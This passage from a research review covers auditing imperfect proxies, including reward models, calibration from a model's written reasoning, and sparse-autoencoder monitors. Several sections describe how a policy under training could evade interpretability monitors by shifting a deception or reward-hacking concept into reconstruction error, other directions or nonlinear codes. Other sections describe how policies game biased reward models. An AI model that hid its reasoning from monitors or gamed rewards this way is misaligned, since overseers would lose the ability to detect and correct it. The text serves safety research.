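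| Income above $50,000 | 3,017 | 19.3%, 14.7% | 24.9%, 18.3% (white men) |
| Simulated disease | 4,000 | 18.9%, 16.0% | 36.8%, 26.5% (older women) |

A simple auditor with a few thousand labels can predict some errors of a far more complex model. The evidence is weaker for the disease task, because Kim and colleagues generated the disease labels by a different formula for each group, which made errors in particular groups likely. On another set of photos, the corrections reduced the error on women from 23.1% to 11.3% but raised the error on men from 0.7% to 3.2%.

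The auditor's effectiveness also depends on the information it is given. With the independent description, the corrected classifier misclassified 12.5% of dark-skinned women. When Kim and colleagues instead gave the auditor the face classifier's own internal representation, the error rate was 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer. Skin colour is of little use in telling men from women, so a network trained for that task may not preserve it, and an auditor that relies on the network's representation may lack the information it needs.

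### What a passed audit rules out

A proxy passes an audit when a particular auditor finds no pattern in its errors above the tolerance. Ye and Li worked out which patterns this excludes. They distinguish the functions the auditor can fit in one round from the larger class on which the corrected predictor ends up unbiased. Each round subtracts another function, so the larger class contains all sums of the auditor's functions and the limits of those sums. If the procedure runs until it converges, the residual is uncorrelated with every function in that class.

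How much larger the class is depends on the auditor. If the auditor fits a constant to each of a fixed list of groups, repeating the audit adds only combinations of those groups. Repetition adds more if the auditor fits decision stumps, which split the inputs at one threshold, such as 300 words. A sum of k stumps can represent any step function of answer length with up to k + 1 constant pieces, so repeated rounds can find an error that rises, falls and rises again as answers get longer.

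Sums of stumps still miss some simple patterns. Suppose that half of all answers are long and, independently, half are flattering. The proxy overrates an answer by one point if it is both long and flattering, or neither, and underrates it by one point otherwise. The average error is then zero among long answers, short answers, flattering answers and unflattering ones, so no stump on length or flattery, or sum of such stumps, can capture the pattern. A decision tree that splits on one feature and then the other can capture it.

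The guarantee also assumes that, in every round, the auditor finds a pattern at least some fixed fraction as strong as the strongest one in the larger class. A less capable auditor may stop early and pass a proxy that still has predictable errors.

Overall accuracy cannot replace an audit. In Ye and Li's simulations, random forests often had a lower overall error than a linear model but a larger average error within subgroups. A developer who switches to a reward model that scores better on a benchmark may therefore get errors that are easier to predict.

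### Patterns in a model's written reasoning

The auditors described so far looked at the input that the proxy scores. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, also used the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer questions from four benchmarks, then asked it whether each answer was correct. The initial score was the probability it gave to "True" over "False". A larger model read only the written reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, retracted an earlier claim or seriously considered several answers. Each question defined a group. The calibration algorithm repeatedly picked the combination of group and score level with the largest squared error, weighted by how common that combination was, and moved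 its score to the observed accuracy.

Calibrating by topic alone left large errors that cancelled out on average. Among computer-security answers scored between 70% and 80%, the mean score (76.1%) was close to the accuracy (74.7%). But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible and 90.6% otherwise, although both groups had nearly the same mean score. Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and it involves fewer than a hundred answers.

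Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 4.5% to 15.0% on the four benchmarks. Calibration within topics stayed about as good. On three of the benchmarks, the reasoning groups alone gave a lower Brier score than the topic groups alone, so the errors seem to depend at least as much on how the model reasoned as on what the question was about.

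Adding more groups doesn't always help. Fedorova and colleagues prove that new groups can lower the Brier score only if they provide information about the errors that the old groups don't. Even then the result can get worse, because the algorithm always makes the largest correction available, which can give the same score to answers that should have different ones.

Fedorova and colleagues also applied the method to safety, using BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. The gains were smaller here. The ten original questions lowered the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.106, well within the margin of error, and five more questions about the safety reasoning lowered it to 0.102. Calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106. They suggest that the method could also predict reward hacking, but they did not test this.

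The method needs only some feature of the written reasoning that correlates with the errors, even if the reasoning isn't an honest account of how the model reached its answer. Clumsy attempts to hide uncertainty could be as useful as open doubt. Fedorova and colleagues keep the calibrated scores out of training, so the model has no incentive to change its reasoning. A developer who used the scores as a reward would create that incentive.

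### Two theories of why predictable error is a defect

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues argue in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their estimator is a hypothetical algorithm G, whose estimate of a mathematical expression Y given a set of arguments Π is written G(Y | Π). For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no arguments, the natural guess for each of the 20 digits is 4.5, so G's estimate is 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5.

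They propose two conditions. Iterated estimation says that, for any smaller set of arguments Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Before G has the proof about the first digit, its estimate of what it will later estimate should be 90. If it already expected to end up at 90.5, it should have moved there. Error orthogonality says that, for any other expression X and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

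G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

G should expect its error on Y to be uncorrelated with its estimate of any other quantity, if that estimate uses only arguments that G has already taken into account for Y.

Replacing the outer G with a real average over many expressions turns these conditions into forms of multiaccuracy with α = 0. Christiano and colleagues prove that an estimator passes a given set of tests exactly when adding any linear combination of the tests to its estimates cannot lower its mean squared error. Correcting an error that the tests predict therefore makes the estimator more accurate. In the length example, subtracting 0.4 from the scores of long answers and adding 0.1 to the rest would lower the mean squared error from 1.04 to 1.

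Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a good general estimator exists. An algorithm might satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing questions about its own estimates and returning the required number, without reasoning any better elsewhere. Requiring accuracy on average also has problems. They prove that, for one family of expressions, it is #P-hard to combine even two simple estimates by linear regression so that the result passes both tests. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. For the permanent, a number computed from a matrix, regression gave an estimator that passed its tests but sometimes returned a negative value for matrices of positive numbers, whose permanent is always positive. An estimator can therefore have no predictable error under the chosen tests and still give absurd results on individual inputs.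 They conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed as a definition of good estimation.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) defines a sound forecaster through betting. Each day, the forecaster sets prices between 0 and 1 on logical statements, and a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. Traders are betting strategies that a computer can run efficiently. A trader exploits the forecaster if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible winnings grow without limit, and a forecaster satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit it. The paper proves that a computable forecaster can satisfy this criterion, but the one it constructs is far too slow for practical use. The criterion also permits predictable errors early on, as long as no trader can profit from them without limit.

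Multiaccuracy has a similar interpretation over a finite sample. Suppose a bettor sells c(x) units of each answer x at the proxy's score f(x) and buys them back at the true value y. Her average profit is E[c(x)(f(x) − y)], the quantity in the definition, so a proxy is multiaccurate if no bettor in the class can make more than α per answer on average. In the length example, selling one unit of every long answer earns 0.4 on each, or 0.08 per answer when averaged over all answers.

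A policy in training gains only when the proxy overrates its answers, whereas a bettor can also profit from underrated answers by staking a negative amount on them. But unlike the bettor, the policy can change which answers the proxy sees. By making every answer long, it would collect 0.4 per answer instead of 0.08. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) shows that auditing still works when predictions affect the outcomes they predict, but its setting excludes predictions that change which inputs arrive.

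## Predictable reconstruction errors in sparse autoencoders

To audit a reward model, a developer has to collect true values, usually careful human judgements. Auditing a sparse autoencoder requires no such labels, because the true value is the activation it is trained to reconstruct. Anyone with access to the model can subtract the reconstruction from the activation to get the exact residual on as many inputs as they like.

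### What the features leave out

An activation x is a list of d numbers, typically a few thousand. The encoder turns it into the strengths of m features, where m is much larger than d:

h(x) = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

Sae(x) = W_dec h(x) + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. In a TopK autoencoder it keeps only the k largest, and in a JumpReLU autoencoder it keeps those above a learned threshold. Training minimizes the squared length of the error,

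e(x) = x − Sae(x)

and some designs add a penalty for using many features or large strengths. The autoencoders in this section often use about 60 features per token, out of tens of thousands.

Suppose a model represents "this is computer code" and "this is deceptive" as two perpendicular directions, and on some token their strengths are 5 and 1. The dictionary has a feature for code but none for deception. If the reconstruction recovers the code component perfectly, the error is exactly the deception component. This error is only 1/26 of the activation's squared length, so by this measure the reconstruction is 96% complete. A safety monitor that reads only h(x) cannot detect the deception component, but the model's later layers receive x itself and can still use that component.

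A concept without its own feature can leave traces in other features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) left one of ten image classes, a fish called the tench, out of an autoencoder's training data. Combinations of the other features could still partly detect it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that an inactive feature means an absent concept in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. For example, a feature for words that start with S can fail to activate on "short" because the feature for the word "short" already supplies that information. A monitor can therefore miss a concept because a feature with a different label represents it, as well as because the concept is in the reconstruction error.

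### Predicting the error from the activation

Any program that can run the autoencoder can compute its error exactly, so an auditor is informative only if it is too simple to do this. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict the error. In the deception example, the error is the component of x along the deception direction. This is a linear function of x, so linear regression would predict it perfectly. A dictionary that lacks whole features should therefore leave an error that is largely linear in the activation.

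They took public autoencoders for three open models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit the regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

| What the regression predicts | Predictor | Variance explained on the test set |
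|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the error | A linear function of x | 70–95% |
| The error vector | A linear function of x | 15–72% |
| Squared length of a larger autoencoder's error | A constant times the smaller one's | High, but lower for pairs further apart in size |

A linear function can predict the squared length of the error exactly if the missing features are perpendicular and each is either off or on at a fixed strength. Suppose the dictionary lacks two such features, A and B, with strengths 1 and 2. When both are on, the squared length of the error is 1 + 4 = 5. A probe that adds the component of x along A to twice the component along B also gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and it gives the right answer when only one feature is on. If strengths vary or directions overlap, the match is only approximate.

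The regressions captured more than the autoencoders' tendency to make reconstructions too small, which was about 10% in the Gemma models. That kind of error would point in the same direction as x, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity with x of only about 0.5. The full activation also predicted the size of the error much better than the current token, the number of active features or the activation's norm did. The exception was the first few layers, where the token was the better predictor and the linear fit was weaker.

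Engels and colleagues summarize the middle row of the table as showing that about half of the error vector is predictable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that this figure is an unweighted average of the variance explained in each coordinate, so it may differ from the predictable share of the total error. They add that the regression finds structure in the error but does not identify any feature there.

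The last row means that larger autoencoders mostly struggle on the same tokens as smaller ones. A developer who buys a bigger dictionary gets smaller errors, but in much the same places. The improvement is also slow. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of variance fits the curve

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^(−0.317)

which gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. The floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone measured, and as Shi and colleagues note, it does not prove that a better method would hit the same limit. The comparison between sizes also covers only the length of the errors. Two autoencoders could have equally large errors on a token and miss different concepts.

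### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues split each error into what they call linear error, which the regression predicts, and nonlinear error, which is the remainder. In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active features, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell slightly.

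They explain this with a model in which the error has three sources:

e(x) = features not yet learned + dense content + error introduced by the autoencoder

Dense content is anything in the activation that a small number of directions can't represent. Introduced error comes from getting the strengths or directions of the learned features slightly wrong. On this account, a bigger dictionary shrinks the linear part of the error by learning features that were missing, but it leaves the introduced error, which makes up most of the nonlinear part.

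Several tests support the split between linear and nonlinear error. The squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error, as expected if the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features. Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part, in a case where the two parts were about equally large. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear one. Its features were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, judged by whether a language model could use a written description of a feature to predict where it would activate. These differences are modest, so they are weaker evidence for a sharp division than the two parts' different behaviour under scaling.

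When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but improved the encoding by searching for a better combination of features on each input, the unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, with almost no change in nonlinear error. Outputs of autoencoders from earlier parts of the network predicted another 4 to 14% of it.

To test the three-source model of reconstruction error, researchers built artificial activations from known features and added noise to imitate dense content and introduced error. The regression method's estimates correlated with the true amounts of noise at 0.98 for dense content and 0.90 for introduced error. But the method did not work as expected when they built the activations from random directions instead of an autoencoder's learned ones. How the method divides the error among sources therefore depends on how features are arranged in real models, which nobody knows.

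For a monitor, nonlinear error is as important as linear error. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's accuracy at predicting text recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

### How much the errors disturb the model

In an earlier experiment in 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with their reconstructions. This changed the next-token probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. Researchers called the errors "pathological" because the autoencoder was trained to minimize distance, yet its errors seemed unusually damaging for their size.

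Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the gap, but questioned the comparison. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a direction chosen uniformly at random mostly points where activations hardly vary, and the model reacts weakly to changes there. As a fairer baseline, they moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two activations from other text. They also tried the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real ones.

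Most of the gap disappeared with either baseline. At layer 6, the reconstruction changed the predictions about as much as the artificial baseline did, but the match varied considerably at other layers. Engels and colleagues, among others, later wrote without qualification that the effect disappears, which slightly overstates the result.

The errors are therefore about as disruptive as ordinary content from other text. This fits the idea that they contain features the dictionary missed, but isn't strong evidence for it. The artificial activations, which matched real ones only in covariance, had nearly the same effect, so errors with no meaningful features could also produce this result if they lay along the right directions.

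### Which features can stay in the error

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that a missing feature has to meet if training is to leave it in the error. He studies an idealized autoencoder that finds the best feature strengths for each input and pays a penalty of weight λ on their sum. Let θ be the angle between a dictionary feature and the missing feature, s the missing feature's strength minus its average, and σ² its variance. The dictionary can be stable only if

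−cos θ lies within (λ/σ²) × the range of s while the dictionary feature is inactive

If the two directions are perpendicular, cos θ is zero, so the range must include zero. This means that while the dictionary feature is inactive, the missing feature must sometimes be above its average and sometimes below. A concept unrelated to the dictionary feature easily meets this condition, but "labrador" does not meet it for the feature "dog", because every labrador is a dog. Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is at zero, which is below its average, so the range is a single negative number. Training can then lower the loss by adding some of the labrador direction to the "dog" feature.

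By this reasoning, a concept that appears across many topics, as deception might, can remain in the reconstruction error. A concept that appears within only one topic would instead merge into that topic's feature, so a monitor would detect the topic but not the concept.

A different result concerns content spread thinly over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified activation made of one strong cue, such as a telltale word, plus content spread evenly over n directions. If the autoencoder keeps the K largest strengths, the share of the spread-out content it captures is on average at most

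(K/n) × (2 ln(2n) + 2)

With 50 active features and 4,000 directions, that is about 25%. The cue is reconstructed almost intact, so an autoencoder can capture the words that usually accompany a behaviour while leaving most of a more diffuse representation in the error.

Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and he derived them for a simpler autoencoder than those Engels and colleagues measured. They are still useful for checking whether a dictionary suits its inputs. An autoencoder for GPT-2 small, trained on web text, had no violations among 14 million pairs of features on similar text, but some on French and German text and on code. In code, the error also contained patterns, mostly involving whitespace, that the existing features should have absorbed. This matters for a policy in training because its outputs can move away from the text researchers used to train and audit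 the dictionary.

### Why a small error can matter

Developers usually judge an autoencoder by the share of variance it explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading this can be. Language models produce a few enormous activation values, which help direct attention and carry little information about the text. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of all variance along a single direction. Autoencoders reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so the overall score says little about the rest. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then

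unexplained share outside that direction ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the dominant direction holds 70% of the variance (w = 70%), so a reported error of 5% of the total variance would mean an error of about 17% outside that direction. This understatement is probably smaller in the Llama regressions of Engels and colleagues, because they dropped the first 200 tokens. Dropping only the first token of each passage reduces w in Llama 3.1 8B from 97% to 3%.

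The dominant direction also makes it harder to choose which features to monitor. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features had a close match, depending on the model.

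Even a correct variance score is a poor guide to which parts of a representation affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the representation of a concept into a small component, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Researchers then replaced one of the two parts with the corresponding part of a second concept. Replacing the small component brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The result shows that a few per cent of the variance can account for most of the effect on behaviour, although the small component was not an autoencoder's error.

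A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has found the right features either. Shi and colleagues cite a test on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions, although a TopK autoencoder found nearly all of them. In a model trained on chess games, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 for detecting known properties of the board, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so the activations contained information that individual features did not capture.

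### From predictable to exploitable

The model was fixed in all of these experiments, so nothing was selecting for activations that the autoencoder would represent badly. The regressions show that the errors have structure, but not that a model would come to exploit that structure during training.

If a monitor flags a response when a "deception" feature is active, only errors that keep deception out of that feature help the policy avoid being flagged. A way of writing or a change in the model's internal representation could cause such errors by reliably moving the concept into the error vector. A regression can predict the error vector well without showing whether it contains deception or something irrelevant to the monitor, such as indentation.

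A linear probe on the full activation can detect whatever is in the linear error, so the more predictable of the two kinds of error is, unusually, also the easier to monitor if the developer knows what to look for. Concepts that remain only in a nonlinear form would be harder to find.

The nearest evidence comes from training against probes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalized models in training when a probe on their activations detected an unwanted concept, such as reward hacking. The penalty can make flagged responses less likely, or it can change the activations so that the same response gets a lower probe score. The second effect requires the training algorithm to pass gradients through the probe.

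When Fel and colleagues allowed this, the original probe became much less reliable, even in runs where the penalty did suppress reward hacking. When they blocked those gradients, it stayed largely reliable. They describe three ways a probe can lose a concept: the concept moves to another direction, disappears from the layer, or persists in a nonlinear code. For example, suppose one number in the activation is randomly +1 or −1, and another equals it when the concept is present and is its opposite otherwise. The product of the two numbers is then +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but the concept can't be read from either number alone. In most of their settings, a newly fitted linear probe could read the concept again, which suggests that the concept had usually just moved to another direction.

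A concept that moves away from a dictionary feature could end up in the error or activate other features. Fel and colleagues tested whether probes could still read the concept from the activation, which doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to show that training against dictionary features moves information into the error.

Such an experiment could work as follows:

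1. Choose a behaviour that the task rewards, such as exploiting a flaw in the tests of a programming task, and find the dictionary features that detect it.
2. Train the model with a penalty on those features while keeping the dictionary fixed. In one set of runs, let gradients pass through the features, and in another block them.
3. At regular intervals, fit new probes for the behaviour to the reconstruction, the linear error and the nonlinear error.
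4. Remove each part of the error in turn and measure whether the behaviour stops.

Researchers would have evidence of exploitation if the behaviour continued, became harder to detect from the reconstruction and easier to detect from the error, and stopped when they removed the relevant part of the error. Removing the error can damage the model generally, so they would need to check that it still performs other tasks. They would also need control runs, some with no penalty and some with a penalty on unrelated features, because any training can push activations away from those the dictionary learned to reconstruct.

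To test whether predictability gives advance warning, the researchers would repeat this for many behaviours, measuring before training how much of each behaviour's representation lay in the linear error. If the behaviours with the largest share later escaped detection by the features more often than the others, the regression would have predicted exploitation. Otherwise, it would have measured only how incomplete the dictionary was.

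## Searching for unknown patterns in reward-model errors

An audit can only find errors that depend on the features it tests. A developer who records the length, bold type and exclamation marks of each response can check for a bias towards any of them, but a reward model takes in the whole text and may have learned to favour something else. OpenAI, for example, found that one of its rewards favoured words for creatures, a feature few developers would have thought to record.

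One remedy is to have a language model suggest features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured responses with redundant spacing and responses with made-up content. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar search for language models that act as judges. The search starts from a library of known biases and rewrites test responses to display those biases. A second model reads the judge's mistakes and explanations and suggests further biases. Those that pass a validation test join the library for the next round.

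### Predicting the score, changing the score, predicting the error

These searches can produce three kinds of finding. A feature predicts the score if responses with it score higher or lower on average. It changes the score if adding it to a response raises or lowers that response's score. It predicts the error if responses with it have a higher or lower average residual.

Suppose answers with headings score 1 point higher than answers without them. Careful writers use headings more often, so the answers with headings really are better by 0.8 points, and only the remaining 0.2 points are error. Adding only headings to a plain answer raises its score by 0.2 points without improving it. Someone who compared only the scores would overestimate the bias toward headings fivefold.

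A feature can also change the score without causing any error. For example, correcting a wrong sum in a mathematics answer raises its score, as it should. Other features predict the error without changing the score. A reward model that can't check legal citations may overrate answers about law, but adding legal terms to a recipe won't raise its score.

Edits can test a reward model for bias without anyone having to measure a response's true value, provided they leave that value unchanged. Any change in the score is then error.

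### Changing one attribute at a time

The simplest test is to generate two responses to each prompt, differing in one attribute, then score both and average the difference across prompts. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used this test to check whether a reward model favoured the word "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote responses to 1,000 prompts with and without the word. Responses with the word scored 5.84 on average, against 5.23 for those without it, and won 76.9% of the comparisons. The paired responses were similar in content but not identical, so the ones that mentioned AI might have been better. That is unlikely, however, because four other reward models gave the responses that mentioned AI lower average scores than the responses that didn't.

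Some attributes allow cleaner pairs. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied formatting. They had a language model write 500 responses in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type, and then delete only the code. A program checked that no Markdown was left, and the researchers read 50 pairs to confirm that the content had not changed.

Changing most attributes of a response requires rewriting it, and a language model that does the rewriting may change more than the attribute. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by first having a model pick out the few words that express the attribute, then limiting the edit as far as possible to the text around them. The paper also cites a method that rewrites each response twice and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, which helps cancel out the rewriter's habits.

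Even a small edit can change the quality of an answer. One example in *RewardExplainer* tests whether a reward model favours answers that get straight to the point. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the original answer contradicts itself about whether they have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised the score from 0.30 to 3.03. But the edit also added a clear, correct statement that the answer had lacked, so much of the increase may have been deserved.

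### Testing explanations with edits

He and colleagues used these edits to train a model that suggests explanations for a reward model's choices. The method works as follows:

1. The reward model scores two responses to the same prompt.
2. An explainer, which is a small open language model, suggests several behaviours that might have earned the higher score, such as restating an equation before solving it.
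3. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
4. The reward model scores the edited responses. An explanation passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.
5. Further training teaches the explainer to prefer the explanations that passed.

For three reward models, 38–48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o and 19–23% for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small, so edits that moved the two scores up or down at random would pass about a quarter of the time. A developer therefore can't be confident in a behaviour until it passes on many pairs.

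To look for biases, He and colleagues explained 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept an explanation only if it passed both edits and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with a human's choice. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the results. For a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, this left six behaviours:

| Behaviour | What it does to a response |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats much the same content at greater length |
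| Polished prestige style | Uses formal or technical wording that sounds expert |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the user's details, constraints or feelings |
| Scope broadening | Adds related topics that the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Sounds firmer than the content justifies |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds precise ranges or confidence levels that make the answer look well calibrated |

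Using only pairs where the reward model disagreed with a human focuses the search on errors, but it doesn't show that these behaviours predict errors. Padding might be just as common in the responses that the reward model rightly preferred. Comparing the two rates would settle this, but would require far more than 50 pairs.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the behaviours matter. He and colleagues trained each reward model further on pairs in which they had inserted one of the behaviours into the worse response. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, RM-Mistral-7B's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7 with the targeted data and to 76.2 with the ordinary data. Across the three models, the gain from ordinary data was about 60–70% as large as the gain from targeted data.

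The targeted data helped more on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for a range of known biases. RM-Mistral-7B went from 69.0 to 74.5, compared with 70.1 for the control, and FsfairX showed a similar pattern. The third model, a newer Skywork model, improved by only about one point on either test. Scores on a general benchmark moved by less than two points in each case.

### Searching over patterns that code can check

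An explanation in ordinary language can be vague about which responses it applies to. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which presents a method designed for text classifiers, avoids this by requiring a line of code for every pattern that returns true or false for any text. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a negation word. Another model checks that the code matches the description, and the procedure merges duplicates.

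The procedure then tests the patterns statistically. It splits the labelled examples into two sets and checks in the first whether each pattern occurs with a particular label more often than chance would predict. A correction limits the expected share of false discoveries. Patterns that pass the first test must pass again on the second set.

Ravuru and Srivastava first applied this search to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They started with 625 candidate patterns, reduced them to 172 distinct ones and selected ten. These results describe only the data. To test whether a classifier used the patterns, they looked at examples where a pattern pointed to the wrong label and checked whether the classifier chose that label unusually often. They then edited the pattern out, had a second model confirm that the correct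 label had not changed, and measured the change in the classifier's output.

BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Heavy word overlap between the sentences was among the strongest patterns, and removing it lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 percentage points.

The pattern most strongly linked to a label, a word like "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten but failed the test on both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model exploits it. But removing the pattern lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some patterns that passed. The pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

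Reviews are a clearer example. Words such as "stupid" and "excellent" strongly predicted whether a review was negative or positive, but none of the 13 testable patterns had a significant effect on the classifier when edited out. Such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect, so their correlation with the label doesn't indicate a defect.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of the method on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. Here they searched for patterns that predicted which response the benchmark preferred, separately for each of its six parts:

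| Part of the benchmark | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic refusals multiplied the odds of being the preferred response by 161 |
| Focus | Length and formatting marked the rejected responses |
| Ties | Length doubled the odds |
| Math | A teacherly opening predicted preference |
| Factuality | Markdown headers were the main signal |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates survived |

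The search did not use a reward model, although they describe its results as recovering known biases of reward models. An apologetic refusal may well be the right answer to a dangerous request. The results identify shortcuts that a reward model could use to do well on the benchmark, but they do not show that any reward model uses them or makes mistakes because of them. A developer could search for errors directly by replacing the benchmark's preferences with the sign of a reward model's residual, but would need a true value for every response.

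### Looking inside the reward model

The methods above treat the reward model as a black box. Researchers with access to its activations can also look for a direction that represents an attribute. Many reward models compute the score from their final activations h by a linear formula, w·h + b, where w and b are learned constants. To find the direction for length, for example, they average the activations for padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones and scale the result to length 1. Call this vector p. They can then remove the direction from any activation:

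h_null = h − (p·h) p

Removing the direction p lowers the score by (w·p)(p·h). Suppose w·p is 0.1, and p·h is 5 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one. The direction then adds 0.5 to the padded answer's score and 0.1 to the concise one's, so removing it eliminates a 0.4 advantage for the padded answer. If w·p were zero, removing the direction would not affect the score, even though a probe could still predict length perfectly from the activations.

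Fein and colleagues call this correction mechanistic reward shaping. They measured six biases in five reward models. Four of the models were recent and close to the state of the art, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. They measured all but the last bias in the table by changing the response or the prompt and observing the effect on the model's choices.

| Bias | Test | Result before correction | Result after removing the direction |
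|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Pad the correct answer | Accuracy rose 34 points in the older model and fell 8–25 in the others | Rose 1; fell 3–6 |
| Hedging | Begin the correct answer with an expression of doubt | Accuracy fell 9–31 points | From a fall of 2 to a rise of 4 |
| Stated confidence | Append "low", "medium" or "high" confidence | Preferred confidence correlated 0.00–0.35 with correctness | 0.04–0.39, but lower than before in two models |
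| Answer order | Move the correct option in a list of four | Accuracy varied across positions with a standard deviation of 15–28 points in the older model and 1–17 in the others | 3–11; 1–16 |
| Agreement with the user | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | Models preferred it on 24–63% of questions they otherwise got right | Mixed, usually with less helpful agreement too |
| Model style | Compare scores with the likeness to ten language models' writing | Average correlation of 0.08–0.12 in absolute value, and up to 0.37 | None reported |

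The correction almost removed the penalty for hedging, but it also made the four newer models do worse by Fein and colleagues' own standard. That standard is that a reward model should score a plain correct answer above a hedged one when it can identify the correct answer. The four models did so in 85–100% of cases before the correction and only 55–77% afterwards. However, their scores came to depend more on whether they could identify the answer. On a broad test of factual questions, for example, one Skywork model had favored the plain version of a correct answer almost every time, whether or not it could identify that answer. After the correction, it favored the plain version 65% of the time when it could identify the answer and 34% when it couldn't.

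Hedging also shows why the choice of features matters. These models gave lower scores to answers that expressed general doubt, whereas RM-Mistral-7B apparently rewarded precise statements of uncertainty. An auditor who used a single feature for "uncertainty" could average the two effects and find little overall effect.

For stated confidence, removing the full direction raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model. Full removal took out useful information in the two models that started with the highest correlations. Half-strength removal worked better for those two, raising one correlation from 0.27 to 0.33 and leaving the other at 0.35. The correction for answer order worked well on the older model but made little difference to most of the others.

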